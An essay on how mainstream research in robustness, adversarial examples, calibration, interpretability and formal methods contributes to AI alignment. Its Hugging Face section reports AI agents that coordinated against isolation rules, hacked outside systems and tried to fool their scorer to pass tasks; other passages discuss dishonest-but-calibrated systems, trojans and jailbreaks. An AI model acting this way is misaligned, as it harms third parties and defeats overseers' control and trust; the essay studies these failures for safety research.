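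The larger figure probably overstates the growth in effort. Some of the increase must come from researchers who already worked on language models and whose topics came to count as safety research as those models became more capable. A team that once studied why a small model gave odd answers may now study why a chatbot helps people build weapons, with the same staff and much the same methods.

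## Robustness and uncertainty: the same failures or different ones

A single distribution shift can cause either of the failures that the argument from failure regimes is meant to separate. A system in unfamiliar conditions may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a failure of capability generalization and the second goal misgeneralization. They study reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of the results of its actions. They think the second failure might be more dangerous, because an agent that has lost its skill can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

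### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents play levels they haven't seen. A program generates as many levels as researchers want, so they can train agents on some and test them on others.

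Langosco's team trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. Once the agents could reach the coin reliably, the team moved it to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

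*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's extra 3.63 points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

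"Go right" is one guess about what the agent had learned. It might instead have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They also examined the agent's "critic", the component that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

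Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal and averages over the possible goals. The other treats it as following a fixed rule with no goal and averages over the possible rules. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward is low in the new conditions and, on average,

*p*(τ | some goal) > *p*(τ | some fixed rule)

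They checked this on artificial paths across a grid of 400 squares. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent had a goal, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge from behaviour.

### Which robustness tests would have caught it?

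The table applies some standard robustness measures to the CoinRun agent.

| Measure | What happens | Does it expose the wrong goal? |
|---|---|---|
| New levels with the coin at the far right | The agent does well | No |
| Changed image contrast | The agent loses its skill | No |
| The most damaging small change to the pixels | Not tried in these experiments, but it would mainly test skill | Probably not |
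| An alarm for unfamiliar inputs | Not tried, but it might react to a coin in an odd place | Only indirectly |
| Coins in varied positions | The agent does little better than a program that runs right | Yes, given that comparison |

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compared the moved coin with the change of contrast, which they used as an example of lost capability. A laboratory that ran only the first three tests could fix every fault it found and still have an agent that ignored coins.

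Ordinary methods can both detect and correct this failure. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. Rohin Shah and his co-authors reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere. Varying the training conditions is a standard robustness technique, and here it corrected a wrong goal. In their 2022 abstract, Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a type of "robustness failure". It is therefore a mistake to strictly separate robustness failures from wrong goals.

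However, somebody has to think of moving the coin, and it is hard to predict how much variation is enough. In a similar experiment, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In his comments on Critch's post, Christiano described the basic goal of this research as finding out whether a system will keep some property when people can test for it only during training. He thought many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if it had appeared in training. If they're right, robustness research is central to alignment, because it is meant to make good behaviour in training carry over to use. The CoinRun agent is a harder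 case because it took the coin every time it finished a training level, so nobody watching would have objected to anything it did.

Separating the two goals was also easy in CoinRun, because the coin is visible and simple to move. To separate them in an agent that learns to please its auditors, developers would need cases in which they know the auditors are wrong. Such cases are hard to produce in areas where the auditors are the best judges available.

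### Newer work on wrong goals

Armstrong's team tried to make the agent discover the ambiguity itself. After training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person picked the correct goal from a pair of images. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals without human input collected it in 65.42%. Both results are clear improvements, but the algorithm is proprietary, two of the paper's five authors worked at a company, Aligned AI, and the test covered only one game.

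*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective to minimizing an agent's maximum regret, which is the difference between the reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent which always runs right misses the coin in one training level out of 1,000 because the coin is out of the way there. Its average reward falls by only 0.1%, which an imperfect training process might not correct. But its regret in that level is as large as possible, so a method that searches for high-regret levels would keep presenting moved coins until the agent learned to collect them.

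The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments on simple grids, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned wrong goals. Existing regret-based methods did better, but didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. These methods need a reward that correctly identifies the coin and a level generator that can move it, so they require less variation in the training levels, but still need the right kind.

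Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that goals can also carry over from earlier training. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Most of the agents learned one target and then a second. Each agent then had to choose between two objects in new mazes, with 276 pairs and 100 attempts per pair. Training had not specified what to do when there were two objects, so the choices could have been erratic.

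Instead they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could greatly change the final preferences.

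Developers train commercial language models in several stages too, so a test of behaviour after the last stage could miss a goal left over from an earlier one. But the agents in this experiment were small networks in toy mazes, so their preferences may not be a good guide to a language model's. Even small agents' preferences differ between experiments. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, but one of Langosco's maze agents, trained to find a yellow line, went for a yellow gem rather than a red line 89% of the time.

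*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and sometimes choose ones they can't reach. The work wasn't designed around goal misgeneralization, but it argues that its methods reduce the problem, because an agent that can judge feasibility will reject some bad targets. This helps only when the wrong goal is also infeasible. An agent can reach the end of a CoinRun level, so a feasibility check wouldn't rule that goal out.

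### Small changes to images

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has designed to make a model err. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, which a classifier nevertheless labels as something else. In a common version of the test, each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change it by at most 8. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker takes an image *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for a change δ such that

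*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, where |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel *i*

Here *f* is the classifier. Researchers report the share of images on which it stays correct under the best attack they can find. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is, and only a proof can rule out that an untried attack would succeed.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that the test has clear rules but rarely matches a real threat. In one of its examples, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can try to evade an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Other attackers can submit any input they like and have no original image to stay close to. Gilmer's team thought most papers on defences studied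 "abstract, toy games" that didn't correspond to any specific security concern. They wanted researchers to give at least one realistic example for each set of rules.

Their criticism applies to papers that claim to improve security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists other reasons for the research, including testing how a system behaves in the worst case. Worst-case behavior matters for alignment too, because a rare failure can cause most of the harm and may not show up in an average score. But the most damaging small change to a photograph is the worst case only among small changes, so a classifier that withstands it may still fail on a picture taken from an unusual angle.

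Gilmer and colleagues also connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the problem behind Kovařík's worry about "Goodharting", and this is a closer link to alignment. If developers train an agent on an automated judge's scores, training will favour whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. The agent is then in much the same position as an attacker, even though nobody intended an attack. Research on making judges hard to fool would therefore help with alignment, whatever the researchers' reasons.

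### Superhuman Go programs

The objection about unrealistic rules doesn't apply to the board game Go, where an opponent may make any legal move. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. In the most effective attack, KataGo incorrectly evaluated the safety of a large group of stones that formed a loop. Human experts could learn the attack and use it without a computer's help.

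Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-made positions from the attack, ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same loop attack.

KataGo's goal was still to win these games, and it failed for lack of skill, so the results aren't direct evidence about wrong goals. They show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a blind spot that retraining doesn't remove. That should worry anyone who plans to use one very capable AI to supervise another, because the supervised system might find its supervisor's blind spot during training.

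### Slow progress on a harder problem

Attackers can also bypass language models' safeguards, and much of the field now works on this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. Even the old problem of resisting small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Researchers can tell when an attack on an image classifier has succeeded because the label is wrong, but with a language model they have to decide whether an answer is harmful. They often use another language model to judge this. Such judges are less reliable than people, and some count any answer as harmful unless the model refused. A defence can also score well by refusing every request, which makes the model useless. And companies may update a model without saying so, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

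Their paper argues from case studies and doesn't measure progress across the field. But all four researchers work in this area, and one, Nicholas Carlini, has spent years testing defences. If they are right, the hundreds of conference papers on adversarial robustness are little evidence that models have become harder to attack.

The change of subject has also made the work more relevant to alignment. "Don't produce harmful answers" is much closer to what developers want from a language model than "keep the same label when the pixels change slightly". The vagueness that makes progress hard to measure comes from the problem itself, and researchers who label their work as alignment face it too.

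### What calibration leaves open

If a calibrated system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, 90 of them should be right. Calibration is useful but fairly undemanding. A system that is right 60% of the time overall would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 60% confidence in every answer, but those reports wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Calibration is relevant to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to training and tests that reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that is only 30% sure of an answer should still guess, because its expected score is 0.3 points instead of zero.

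They propose telling the model how confident it must be and penalising errors to match. With a threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75% the cost is three points, so a guess with a probability *p* of being right is worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The expected score from guessing is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. The model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, so it scores better by saying it doesn't know. The proposal changes what developers reward, which makes it relevant to alignment as well as accuracy.

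A calibrated system may still be dishonest. Suppose one system is unsure about 100 questions, gives its best answer to each with 90% confidence, and gets 90 right. A second system internally represents the correct answer to all 100, but it gives false answers to ten because that serves its goal, and it also states 90% confidence every time. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, and their records look the same.

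A stricter score doesn't separate them either. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong, and lower scores are better. Both systems score

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

The second system could have scored 0 by answering honestly with full confidence, so training on this score would discourage the lies if the graders knew the right answers. When they don't know the answers, they can't calculate the score. Calibration compares what a system reports with the facts, while honesty depends on whether the report matches what the system represents as true. To check for honesty, researchers need evidence besides the system's answers.

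### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

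Each agent had to break into a test program using one particular weakness, and its instructions ruled out other methods. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks still looked for a way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

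The agents competently pursued something OpenAI didn't want, so this was plainly not a loss of skill. It is less clear that it was goal misgeneralization in Langosco's sense, which requires an agent to score badly on the reward it was trained for. Here the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by a forbidden route, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers. That looks more like a faulty reward, one that reinforces something its designers didn't intend. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it could have come from rewarded cheating, a substitute goal or something else. One researcher noted that the agents had sometimes been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they helped each other so readily.

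An error of competence also contributed. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by the forbidden route, so they worked hard to find a way to fool it. Had they known otherwise, many would probably have submitted their answers straight away and had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Correcting this mistake might have prevented the worst of the harm, even with the wrong goal still in place. This suggests that work on errors can sometimes reduce dangerous behaviour, although in another case a better-informed agent might do more damage.

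Of the methods in this section, varied training and testing seems the most relevant. Developers could include impossible tasks and check that agents report them and stop, much as Langosco's team moved the coin. They could also give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, for the same reason that Kalai's team wants tests to stop penalizing "I don't know". Better calibration alone would have helped little, since many agents were already confident, and apparently right, that their tasks were impossible. Resistance to small changes in inputs was not relevant to this case.

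Detecting unusual activity could help, but only if people respond well to the alarm. On July 4 the agents' heavy use of an internal server caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the server, but the attack came after it restarted those evaluations. Ordinary computer security might have kept the agents isolated whatever their goals were.

METR's investigators had too many long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misrepresented some of what happened.

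### What to count from each area

Research on distribution shift bears on alignment when it helps to separate an intended goal from another that earns the same reward in training, as the regret-based methods do. Making a classifier more accurate on blurred photographs may make a product safer, but it doesn't help with that problem. A search for "robustness" would return both kinds of paper, so counting by keyword can't distinguish them.

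The useful results in adversarial robustness reveal rare failures under a system's real conditions of use or make judges and monitors harder to fool. Another percentage point of accuracy under tiny pixel changes probably contributes very little unless the method also works on a much wider range of inputs.

Methods from uncertainty research can be used to decide when an agent should stop and ask for help, as in the hypothetical X-ray paper, and to reward a system for admitting ignorance. They assume, but can't establish, that the system's reported confidence is an honest attempt to be accurate, so they should count for much less with anyone whose main worry is a system that hides what it knows.

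## Explainability: what older academic methods contribute

Calibration can't expose a system that hides what it knows, so the obvious next step is to look inside it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* notes that 6 of 11 current proposals for aligning AGI relied on transparency (direct human access to what a system has learned), and Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness. Universities produce a great deal of research on explaining models, which the essay calls "a huge academic fad". But many of the researchers aren't trying to find out how a model works inside.

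### Explaining a decision or finding its mechanism

Post-hoc explanation gives a user an account of a decision after a model has made it, for example by marking the entries in a loan application that counted most. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computation inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as specifying that computation completely.

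Researchers seldom get that far, but they have explained some pieces. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its components find an earlier A, and others pick out the letter after it. A post-hoc method might show only that the earlier Bs mattered. The mechanistic account also predicts that disabling those components will make the model worse at continuing repeated patterns, which researchers can check.

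A commenter on the 2020 essay, who was introducing AI models into radiology clinics, believed that over 90% of explainability work did very little to help people understand mechanisms and was therefore irrelevant to existential safety. He thought most of it aimed to increase users' trust, often by showing them "pretty pictures" without measuring whether trust increased or was deserved. He considered tools for finding and checking mechanistic explanations still very neglected. The 90% figure is his impression, though he cited two lines of research to support it.

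### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. The simplest kind measures how much the score *S* for a class would change if each pixel of the image *x* changed slightly:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

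Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. A doctor using one of these methods could get a convincing outline of a tumour from a network with random weights.

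Two other methods, including integrated gradients, produced maps that could easily mislead a person. After the team scrambled several layers, a bird was still visible in the map, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original map.

These results justify some of the commenter's scepticism, although they cover only particular methods, two of which passed. Passing doesn't prove much, since a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it. Other academics have since used the test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method in its comparison passed a full randomisation test, though on a simple network and artificial images.

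### Do explanations help people predict a model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 responses. The study used two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

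In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and made another round of predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of the case, before and after seeing an explanation. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that students couldn't do well by giving the true answer.

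They tested five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case and lists the features with the largest weights. Anchor finds rules under which the output would probably stay the same. The decision-boundary method shows a few edits that would reverse the output. The prototype method uses a model that classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples, and the composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test.

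| Explanation | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME's gain on tabular data and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one. But 16 of the changes were positive, and the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so a study of this size could easily miss a real gain of five points. The results are therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help at all, and better evidence that they help less than people hope. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes mixed results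 from other studies. In one, highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about it, but another found some explanations of text models useful.

Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. They rated the composite method among the best, although it produced no clear improvement. These measurements support the commenter's worry about trust, since people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model.

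The two papers support heavily discounting post-hoc explanation, but neither carries a safety label. Adebayo's team was at Google Brain and gave debugging, regulation and bias as reasons for wanting explanations. Hase and Bansal were at the University of North Carolina and wrote about user trust and fairness. Anyone hoping to catch a deceptive model by looking inside it needs tests like theirs. Even if the 90% figure is right, the remaining papers may include some of the best available checks on safety-labelled work.

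### Casper's charge of reinvention

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, made a related complaint about safety-labelled research in twelve online posts, beginning with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). He thought saliency maps were unlikely to matter much, but he was nearly as critical of mechanistic interpretability. In his view, safety researchers relied on hand-picked results from toy models, and engineers working on real alignment problems seldom used those researchers' tools.

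*EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* argued that safety researchers working on interpretability were too isolated from the rest of the field and had repeated some of its work under new names. They had studied at length why a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Academics had long been working on a very similar problem, which they called disentanglement. Safety researchers who wanted to find out what a model internally represents as true risked reinventing another academic method, the probe.

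Casper's most important example for alignment is the trojan, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Security researchers study trojans that an attacker has planted. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to pursue its own goal poses much the same technical problem, because in both cases the trigger is hard to find during development. If Casper is right, trojan research is an exception to the rule that research without a safety label deals only with errors of competence.

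A reader agreed with him and suggested another case of duplication. A safety group had developed "causal scrubbing", which tests an explanation of a network by altering the network's internal activity. The group had apparently not engaged deeply with similar academic work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts.

Duplication wastes effort, but if people trying to solve alignment keep arriving at problems that academics have already studied, those problems probably matter for alignment. The academic solutions may still not be any good. Casper thought researchers should find out by applying both kinds of method to the same practical task and judging them by the same standard.

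### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the most prominent tool of mechanistic interpretability after two influential papers in 2023, but they build on a much older idea called dictionary learning. This method describes each observation as a combination of a few entries from a large "dictionary" and learns the entries from the data. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes, and the learned entries resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Engineers have used related methods to compress signals and remove noise.

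Applied to a language model, the method works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations at one layer. Each word or part of a word gives a list of numbers, *x*, often a few thousand long.
2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list, *f*. Its entries are called latents, and none of them can be negative.
3. A decoder gives each latent its own direction, *d*ᵢ, and adds these directions together in proportion to the latents. The result is an approximation of the original activations, *x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *c* is a constant.
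4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises active latents, so most of them end up at zero for any given word.
5. Researchers examine the passages that activate a latent most strongly and describe what they have in common. They often use another language model to write the description.

Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept, such as Italy or bad grammar, but the training doesn't guarantee this. The penalty can also make the SAE understate a latent's value. If the most accurate value is 10 and λ is 2, minimising (10 − *f*)² + 2*f* gives 9. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposed a design to reduce the penalty's side effects.

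### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers start with examples already sorted into groups, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the model's activations *x* for each. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Academics were using probes on neural networks by 2016, for example to find where a language model stores grammatical information.

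*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from the front page. The ordinary probes used a model's raw activations, while the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. The team expected SAEs to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test cases, because a probe restricted to meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern.

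For most comparisons, the team tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a researcher who tries several methods, chooses whichever does best on one set of data, and is then judged on another. With plenty of training data, this researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. With mislabelled or unfamiliar data, the team compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one and again found no advantage.

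One latent seemed to represent living rooms. On English text, it scored 0.99 at identifying sentences that contained the phrase "living room", where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, which showed that it was detecting the English phrase rather than the idea.

The choice of comparison also mattered. When both kinds of probe used only the last word of each text, the SAE probes did better than the ordinary ones 2.2% of the time. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used the whole text while the ordinary probes still used only the last word. Once the team gave the ordinary probes the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

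Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on a safety team at Google DeepMind tested a task closer to alignment, detecting harmful intent in prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, then tried them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of these used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes based on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

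The Google DeepMind team had listed scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals in an earlier update. After this experiment, it made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. The decision also rested on similar failures reported by several other groups and on the many known faults of SAEs, some of which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes.

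On these tasks, an older academic method beat the one that safety-labelled researchers had put so much work into. This is evidence against any rule that counts every safety-labelled paper in full and discounts all others. If the field did over-invest in SAEs, a count of labelled papers overstates its progress for the same reason that a count of all explainability papers would.

Credit is hard to divide between academia and safety research, though. The linear probe came from academia, but researchers who label their work as safety applied it to harmful requests and showed how well it worked. Kantamneni's project was part of MATS, the programme for new safety researchers, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says "we really wanted SAEs to win!" The team published the opposite result anyway, so strongly wanting a result doesn't always bias the findings.

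A probe also finds only what it was trained to find. The DeepMind team could collect thousands of harmful requests, but nobody has thousands of confirmed examples of an advanced system hiding its goal. SAEs don't need labeled examples, so they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. The team saw a small instance of this when they found that a latent that responded to question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The team removed this flaw before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe.

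Even here the advantage may be slight. Kantamneni's team used latents to find similar flaws, including mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but found that ordinary probes could have detected them too. They also warn that success at probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not improve a probe much.

The 2026 results for SAEs are no better. Researchers can't normally check whether latents match a model's real concepts, because nobody knows what those concepts are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data built from chosen features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but after this result SAEs need strong evidence from elsewhere before anyone relies on them to find a hidden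 goal.

The title recalls the 2018 tests of saliency maps, and the worry is again that a method can produce plausible results without finding anything real. Academics had also met this problem with probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe studies from 2018 and 2019 in which poorly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Later researchers addressed this with controls and simpler probes. Safety researchers who knew that literature would have had good reason to demand similar controls for SAEs from the start.

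### A method or a community?

The dispute over who did what first is partly about the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use. In its strictest technical sense, the word describes research that identifies causal steps inside a network. More loosely, it covers any study of a network's internals. Some people use it for whatever a particular community produces, and others for all research on interpreting AI.

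Whether work with a linear probe qualifies depends on the definition. A probe that only detects grammatical information inside a model meets the loose technical definition but not the strict one, because the model might not use that information. If the researcher also alters the information and the model's output changes as expected, the work meets the strict definition too. Under the community definition, only the researcher's background counts.

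Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which then dominated research on image classifiers. The distinction made sense for image classifiers, but language researchers were already using probes and studying neurons and other internal features, often with causal experiments. When Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they were continuing an existing field under a new name. Many who joined them came from outside language research and joined because they worried about existential risk. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on forums and chat servers that academics didn't read.

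Academics complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work, and one, Jacob Andreas, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, shows how hard it was to separate mechanistic work from other work. Nanda classed activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but he classed the paper he credited with the technique as not mechanistic.

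Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community with the field's popularity and much of its energy and money, which is a real contribution even where the methods are old. The two groups have since drawn closer. The reader of Casper's post thought safety researchers had neglected Christopher Potts's earlier work, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts describes a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the company Goodfire organised.

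Many academics now call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders like the term, so the label is a poor guide to how much the research has changed. The 2026 conference count treated interpretability as safety research but not explainability, which means a probing paper could change class because its author had adopted a fashionable word. Saphra and Wiegreffe think people concerned about alignment may eventually lose interest in interpretability and take some of the funding with them, while other researchers continue the same work. A count based on labels would then show a decline in safety research even if the experiments had not changed.

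## Formal methods and fairness: who supplies the specification

Even a complete account of what a network computes wouldn't settle whether it should compute that. Someone has to decide what the network should do, and formal methods and fairness research both need that decision stated exactly. A verifier can prove only a statement that someone has written down, and a bank can equalise error rates between groups only after choosing which errors to compare. Mainstream researchers in both areas know a great deal about what follows from a specification, but how much this helps with alignment depends mostly on where the specification comes from.

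### A proof about one neuron

Take a single artificial neuron that computes *y* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*). The maximum replaces any negative result with zero, as neurons in many networks do. Suppose that *a* can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* anything between 0.1 and 0.3. A tester would try some pairs of values and hope not to miss a bad one. Interval bounds cover every pair at once:

1. Doubling *a* gives a number between 0.8 and 1.2.
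2. The smallest possible value of 2*a* − *b* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. Both are positive, so the maximum changes nothing and *y* lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

If the specification requires *y* to stay above 0.4, these three steps prove that it does. Proofs appeal to anyone worried about a system that behaves well only when observed. Such a system could pass 3,000 tests, but a proof about all inputs also covers those it would treat as signs that it is unobserved.

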